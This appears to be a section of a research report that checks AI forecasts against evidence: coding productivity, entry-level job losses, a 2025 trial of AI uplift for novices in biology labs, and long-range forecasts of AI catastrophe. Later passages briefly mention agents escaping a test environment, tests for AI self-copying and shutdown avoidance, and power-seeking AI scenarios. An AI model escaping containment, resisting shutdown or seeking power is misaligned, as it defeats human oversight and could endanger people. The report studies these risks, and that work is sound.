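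Once a firm uses AI, other stages of work can limit the effect. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers using every generation of tools made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases of finished software. New apps have become more common in online stores since mid-2025, but people's total use of newly launched apps hasn't increased.

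Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the relationship is:

Output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

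The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1, raising code alone to 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Large economic effects would therefore come only once firms changed how they review and release software, or once AI could also review and release it.

Even a 30% gain in productivity could eliminate many jobs if customers wanted no more software than before, because a firm could produce the same number of releases with 23% less work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). If demand also grew by 30%, the firm would need all its developers. Any cuts would probably fall on people who write routine code, often juniors, because the firm would still need experienced staff to check the results.

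Hiring cuts also take years to fully affect employment. Suppose everyone starts work at 22 and leaves the 22-to-25 age group four years later, and firms cut hiring by 20% and then keep it at that level. Employment in the age group falls by 5% after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four. The payroll gap grew at about this steady pace. If it had started from zero in November 2022 and widened evenly to 15% by July 2025, it would have reached 20% by June 2026, and the actual figure was 19%. A single early cut could therefore explain the widening without better models or wider adoption. But young people change jobs often, so a single cut should have taken full effect sooner than in this example. The continued widening is thus weak evidence that the pressure on hiring kept growing.

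### Forecasts of job losses and how they stand

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He assumed that models would keep improving, so the forecast covers both present and future systems. He gave no probability and no precise definition of an entry-level job.

The early end of his range has passed without the effects he forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no widespread job loss up to June 2026, and even among recent graduates unemployment was 5.6%, well below 10%. The later end, May 2030, is still to come. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups, used here as a stand-in for entry-level white-collar staff, is 11% below its November 2022 level, an average fall of about 3% a year. To reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030, it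 would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on. More capable models could conceivably cause such a sharp break with the trend.

Employers' forecasts have a shorter horizon and mostly concern tools they already know. NACE, an association of American colleges and employers, asks firms how many graduates they plan to hire. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the median plan for the class of 2026 was a 2.4% cut in the autumn survey and a 5.6% increase by spring. These plans reflect the whole economy as well as AI, but a forecast that switches from a cut to an increase within months is a poor basis for projecting to 2030.

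Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 about how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce hiring, 5.5% expected an increase and 63% expected no effect. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a reduction and 10.1% an increase, contrary to Rost and Stephany's prediction that managers would expect to hire more experienced people. The answers can be compared with actual hiring in 2028, but only for direction, because answers such as "slightly decrease" don't specify an amount. The sample also over-represents large firms.

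Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was easier to check because it gave an occupation and a date, and it turned out wrong. Forecasts of job losses would be more useful if they gave the occupation, the age group, the date and the number of jobs expected without AI.

### Building a projection with no new models

The simplest no-new-model projection of job losses multiplies three shares:

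Share of jobs lost = task exposure × adoption × substitution

Task exposure is the share of work that present models can do, adoption is the share of that work in firms that use the models, and substitution is the share of the affected work for which firms cut staff instead of producing more. Multiplying invented values of 40% for exposure and 20% for substitution by the Census figure of 22% for adoption gives 1.8% of jobs.

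Even a loss that small could produce a gap of 19% among workers aged 22 to 25, because they make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample and bear most of the loss when firms cut jobs by not hiring. The percentage loss among young workers is the overall percentage loss multiplied by the share of it that they bear, then divided by their share of all jobs, here taken as 10%.

Adoption rose by 4 percentage points in the eight months to July 2026. If it keeps adding half a point a month, it will reach 40% in July 2029. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach about 54% by then.

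| Share of firms using AI | Loss of all jobs | Loss for ages 22 to 25 if they bear half | Loss for ages 22 to 25 if they bear all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (July 2026) | 1.8% | 9% | 18% |
| 40% (July 2029, steady growth in points) | 3.2% | 16% | 32% |
| 54% (July 2029, steady percentage growth) | 4.3% | 22% | 43% |

The 2026 figures show that modest use of AI could produce a large gap among young workers, but they are not evidence that it did. The 2029 figures show how much harm could follow from wider use if the other inputs stayed the same.

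Most of the projection's inputs are unknown. Exposure ratings estimate which tasks a model could help with, which may differ from the tasks a firm would trust it to do. The Census survey measures adoption by the number of firms, but the projection requires adoption weighted by the amount of exposed work. Nobody has measured how job losses divide between young and old workers after removing the effects of remote work and interest rates.

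Substitution is probably the hardest to estimate. In a survey experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 for standardised tasks, and about half a point lower for tasks that require judgement. The kind of work affected their answers, but a point on the scale can't be converted into a number of jobs.

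The price of AI labour and employment law also affect how many people lose work. In the labour-market simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI workers that cost 70% of a human wage put about 12 people out of work in a market that began with 250 positions. When the simulation banned dismissals, the loss fell to 5, all because firms hired AI instead of people. When dismissals were allowed, unemployment was about 9 percentage points higher soon after AI arrived but 4.5 points higher at the end, because firms expanded and many of those dismissed found work again. A forecaster who assumed the early rise would persist would have overstated the lasting effect by a factor of about two.

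Coding tools give a rough idea of how much such a projection can miss. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete, the earliest of these tools, raised releases by about 10%. The agents that followed brought the increase to 30%. A projection made in 2022 that allowed for no later tools would therefore have missed about two thirds of the gain.

Some of the harm from present AI would appear only after 2029, even if developers released no new systems. Firms train beginners by giving them simple work, so a firm that hires no beginners in 2026 will have no one in 2036 with ten years of its training. Payroll data for 22- to 25-year-olds can't show that loss, and by then it will be hard to tell which generation of AI caused it.

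## Biological weapons risk: expert forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so forecasters have no payroll data, crash reports or incident counts to extrapolate from. Researchers have instead asked experts for probabilities. In 2025 a randomised trial also measured whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, which is one step towards causing an epidemic. Forecasters had made predictions about the result, so the trial tested their judgement as well as the models.

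### Forecasts that assume a capability

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 study that used such forecasts. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026.

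The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Superforecasters gave similar estimates.

Those two figures limit what a person who believes both can think about the capability itself:

P(epidemic) = P(capability) × P(epidemic | capability) + P(no capability) × P(epidemic | no capability)

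The vertical bar means "given". The last term can't be negative, so the chance of the capability is at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, but the experts did think the capability was distant. Most expected models to reach the surveyed capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent put the virology threshold after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had met that threshold by April 2025, before the study came out.

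Once a condition has come true, the conditional forecast should become the ordinary one, but the ordinary forecast apparently didn't rise to 1.5% here. In a later survey by the same institute, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although that survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys used different panels, so no individual necessarily contradicted an earlier answer. There is also a good reason not to move to 1.5%. People who imagined a model passing the test by early 2026 were probably imagining much faster progress in general, including models useful at the laboratory bench, and a high test score alone is weaker evidence of risk than such broad progress would be.

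Experts in the study also forecast the effect of safeguards, this time assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove nearly 90% of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The lower figure also assumes that developers keep the most advanced models closed. Anyone who can download a model can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, as with deepfake tools.

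The experts' figure for a world in which half of all non-experts can make a dangerous virus (1.25%) is lower than their figure for one in which a model has done well on a test (1.5%). This is odd, because the first world should be far riskier. The experts' figures are probably precise enough to distinguish "AI helps a lot" from "AI doesn't help", but not to make much finer distinctions.

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs is not a practical way to check such forecasts. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%.

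### What the novices managed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

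The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

On single tasks the AI group usually did a little better. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates on the three core tasks of 69%, 16% and 18% with AI, against 55%, 18% and 12% without it. The AI group was ahead on both of the other tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task, it estimates an uplift (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is an 86% probability that AI helped at all, and an uplift much above 2.6 is unlikely.

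The pooled model puts the uplift for the full three-task sequence at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task uplift of 1.42 would give almost 3, but that calculation assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the others. If it had been, the rates above imply that only one or two people with AI and about one without would have completed all three tasks. In fact, four with AI and five without did, so a few capable people probably account for much of the success. Improving the average on one task may therefore add few people who can complete all three.

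The trial was too small to measure an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.32-fold increase from 6.6%.

### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result after it had begun but before anyone knew the outcome. The last column below divides one median by the other, which only approximates the uplift a typical forecaster expected.

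| Source of the figures | Completed core tasks, internet only | Completed core tasks, with AI | With AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Although the trial was small, it is strong evidence against these success rates. If 27% of people like these could complete the core tasks with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280.

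Superforecasters came closest to the observed success rates and virologists were furthest off, but the virologists better predicted how much AI would help (last column). They expected AI to raise success by a third, almost exactly the 1.32-fold increase that the pooled analysis later estimated, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists badly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, with or without AI, perhaps because they had long since stopped finding it hard. Forecasting harm from AI requires estimating both the success rate without AI and how much AI raises it, and neither group got both right.

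The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. The gap between the virologists' forecast for the AI group and everyone else's was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), and all 77 people predicted a single event.

### From a trial result to an estimate of deaths

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

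The forecasters' large error about the trial did not require a large change to their outbreak forecast, because the outbreak question includes laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices and chatbots, and concerns the models of 2028. Their other answers suggest how much of the risk they attributed to novices. They gave a median outbreak probability of 0.3% if about 5% of people with AI completed the core tasks in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie close to a straight line, which reaches about 0.2% where no novice succeeds. On that reading, about two thirds of the 0.3% came from other sources, so no trial of novices could have removed it.

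Other researchers have tried to build the link between skill and deaths explicitly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and multiplies six estimates:

Deaths a year = people with a given level of training × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who would try × share of attacks that start an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

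Righetti, who also helped lead the trial, models what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped attackers plan. Under these assumptions, and without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their medians had the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

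Righetti's estimate of 14,000 is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. It is the median of many simulated results. A government that wants the average loss should use the mean, which is higher because of a few terrible cases. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as quantities calculated by multiplication often do, a range that wide implies a mean of nearly 60,000.

The trial bears on only one of the six estimates, the share of people able to make a virus. Its 95% interval for the effect of AI on completing the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of Righetti's 10-point threshold, even on tasks easier than making influenza. Righetti assumes that about 1% of science graduates could make such a virus without AI, so his scenario is an 11-fold increase. Applying the trial's 1.42-fold increase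 to the same 1% gives 1.4%. A 40% increase in success could therefore be far too small to matter in this model.

The share of people who would try is the hardest of the six quantities to estimate. Righetti estimates that it is below one in a million per year, even among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. No experiment can measure this share, and doubling it would double the estimated number of deaths.

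### Too little on benchmarks, too much in the laboratory

Across the two surveys, forecasters expected models to take years longer to pass a written test than they did, and then expected far more practical help from those models than the trial found. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Experiments done entirely on computers fit the pattern. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval for a typical task.

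Novices lose some of the benefit of AI before they enter a laboratory. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models alone score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices using AI scored 28%, which is still better than the 22% average of the leading experts who took parts of it. People who don't know the subject ask vaguer questions and can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. A model's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its users will do.

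This evidence does not establish a general rule. The practical half of the pattern rests on nine people who completed the core tasks, four in one group and five in the other, and the forecasts come from one institute, in one field. Each half may also have an explanation that has little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters generally tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. Here the forecasters also overestimated the results of the group without AI, by almost a factor of two.

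There are exceptions. The trial's planners had expected one core task to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, the know-how people normally pick up by working beside someone experienced, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Forecasters also do not always overestimate AI's effects in the world. Outside biology, the trend-line forecast of recorded AI incidents for 2025 was too low.

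The original forecast of 27% was about five times too high. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median forecast of the success rate with AI in future trials to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Dividing these new forecasts by five would correct the same error twice, giving roughly 1% and 2%, well below what beginners achieved without AI.

### Results that arrive after the models have changed

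The participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks, and the organisers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, to check whether the quick benchmarks used between trials are still informative. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, so a trial six months after release is too late for a model that anyone can download.

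A trial can also give a wrong estimate of what people could do with the models it tests. The estimate here may be too low, because four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and users may become more skilled with experience. But it may also be too high, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, and a real attacker could not count on any of that.

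The best evidence on newer models comes from a reanalysis of the trial's data. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks. One core task begins with choices that people make on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that only 29 had made a choice that could have worked, which puts success at the manual stage as high as 41%. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from a model, and 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, according to the reanalysis.

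This is a good but limited reason to expect more uplift from newer models. The 29 may have been the most able participants, and if so, the rest would have had a success rate below 41% even with perfect advice. If all 60 people who started the task had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. They would still have had two other core tasks to complete.

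Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic skills. If so, a trial built around a demanding sequence of tasks could find no effect even as the danger from simpler misuse grew. However, they argue from their own laboratory experience and provide no rate that a forecaster could use.

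During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Their concern reflected a lack of evidence and is compatible with the trial's result. Anthropic later reported a test of its 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The effect was larger and clearer than in the novice trial, but the test measured experts' written plans, so it can't replace a new laboratory measurement.

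No repeat of the trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026, though Active Site says it is committed to running one. The forecasts of 7% and 11% are therefore untested, and a repeat of the same size would barely test them. If the true success rate with AI were 7%, chance could produce between two and nine successes among 77 people. A true rate of 11% would produce eight or nine on average, which is within that range. To tell the two rates apart reliably, the trials of 2026 and 2030 would each need about 800 people using AI.

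## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100

The biology forecasts covered a few years, and a laboratory trial could test one step in them. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 cover several decades and concern an event that has never happened. They also depend almost entirely on systems that nobody has built.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

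According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone could revise their forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task.

The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100, because nobody will know the answer for decades. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, but if everyone else makes the same mistake, the forecaster who predicts that mistake scores best.

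The table shows the median forecasts for AI from a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
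| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Nobody asked the forecasters how much risk would remain if developers released no more models, but the timing of the risk they forecast gives an idea. Of the catastrophe risk they forecast by 2100, superforecasters placed less than 1% before 2030, and AI experts placed about 3%. Both groups placed more than half after 2050. These shares are approximate because they come from subtracting medians, but on any reading nearly all of the forecast harm comes from future systems.

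The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about what advanced AI would do than about when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that, by 2070, AI would exist that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

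In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from differences in general pessimism.

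The choice of experts also affects the result. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A sample of AI experts who know little about safety research could err the other way, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those who knew least about it were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether learning about the subject makes people worry or worried people choose to learn about it.

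Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, which is plausible, but even a hundredfold effect would turn 3% into 0.03%.

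### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The AI questions included some about language models' scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

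| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress was fast, and both groups underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, but the pattern suggests that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

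Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a baseline that assumed no change or one that simply continued the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

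The baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur. For extinction, the no-change forecast is a risk of zero. That forecast has been right every year so far and would stay right until the year extinction happened, so a good record over three years is no reason to adopt it for 2100.

Short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, although the institute had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

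That result does not mean that the forecasts for 2100 are wrong, or that they are all equally good. Luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The people most and least worried about AI had also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 short-range indicators, and questions that both sides answer the same way can't show which side is right.

A rough calculation shows how much the AI results could change the forecast of someone who did think them relevant. Suppose a reader trusted both groups equally in 2022 and so put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 7%, the average of the superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12%. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes probably had the same cause, faster progress in language models than either group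 expected. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the reader should trust the experts about three times as much as the superforecasters, which raises the risk to 9.5%. If they count as four independent pieces, the reader should trust the experts about 65 times as much, and the risk rises to just under 12%.

Even the most generous reading of the evidence does not double the estimate. That reading also assumes that someone who predicts test scores well can predict mass deaths well, which the tournament's results did not support.

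Reciprocal scoring measures how well forecasters predict other people's answers. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Both figures are well below their groups' medians. Hadshar points out, however, that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already know each other's views.

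### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Participants forecast the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group ended with a median of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%.

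The concerned participants had started with a 25% forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.10%. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Misunderstanding or lack of effort therefore explains little of the gap between their forecasts.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about 5%, or roughly one point.

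An example with invented numbers shows why even a good test does so little.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Chance that the test finds the abilities | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk if it finds them | 23% | 0.6% | 22.4 |
| Risk if it does not | 18% | 0.07% | 17.9 |

A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. The concerned forecaster's two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, average 20% (0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × 18), and the sceptic's average 0.12%, the same as their current estimates. The gap should shrink only because the two disagree about how likely the abilities are. If the true chance of the abilities is 25%, midway between the two forecasters' estimates of it, the expected gap is 19.05 percentage points, about 4% less than today. In this example,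 finding the abilities would widen the gap, because it would raise the concerned forecaster's estimate by more points than the sceptic's.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. Such an escape is a step towards surviving human attempts at shutdown, but it is much easier than surviving them.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They nearly agreed on the risk of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

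Much of the disagreement about 2100 is about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Better data on AI models will not show which starting point is right.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also split a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith (2022) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking. They make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out.

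| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
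| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the 5% figure in 2021 and by May 2022 had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result ranged from about 1% with low values for the steps to about 40% with high values. He writes that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

Splitting a forecast of catastrophe into more steps can lower the estimate, because many people hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance gets 0.9⁶, or 53%, and 80% a step gives 26%. If all six steps were in fact certain, this caution would have cut the forecast by about half in the first case and three quarters in the second. The same bias raises the estimate when the steps describe safety. If humanity survives only when six precautions all work, and each is given a 90% chance of working, the same calculation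 gives a 47% chance of disaster.

Carlsmith discusses this bias himself, and adds that people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true, so their estimates for the later steps are too low. His 5% also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, for which he would add a percentage point or two. But he argues that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. He therefore restated the argument with fewer steps and in positive terms, though he doubted that this removed much of the bias.

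Nobody can check the 5% estimate itself, but its separate steps can be checked as systems are built. Progress since 2022 is mostly evidence about the first two steps. A reader who now considers both certain and keeps the other four probabilities gets 9.9%, so even a perfect forecast of capabilities would only about double the estimate. The other four steps depend on how future systems behave and how people respond. Their probabilities may have changed too, since faster progress leaves less time to make the systems safe.

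### Dated scenarios

A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* describes one possible future and gives a time for each development. It depends on assumptions about what future systems can do, when they appear, and how companies and governments react. Being this specific makes it easy to compare with events, but almost certain to be wrong in at least one detail. If each of ten details is 90% likely given that the earlier ones come true, the chance that all ten come true is about 35%.

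A fair assessor grades each detail of a scenario separately and distinguishes a late event from one that never happens. If an event is forecast for 24 months after publication, and the scenario's early milestones arrive at two thirds of the predicted speed, the adjusted forecast is 36 months. This adjustment assumes that later milestones slip in the same proportion, but in a scenario where AI speeds up AI research, a small early delay could grow or disappear.

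The published dates are not always the ones the authors consider most likely. For example, three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030 or later in their joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

Early success with a scenario's technical details would be only weak evidence for its ending. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was much more accurate about the technology than about its effects on society, and a catastrophe scenario has to be right about both.

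Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could also choose in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A scenario used this way can help even if its dates are wrong, but it can still mislead if vivid details draw attention away from dangers that no scenario describes.

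### Experts ranking 24 risks

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds and shows them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Each expert rated the severity and likelihood only of risks within their own field. The study covered the five years to 2030, so its results are not forecasts for 2100, though they can easily be mistaken for them.

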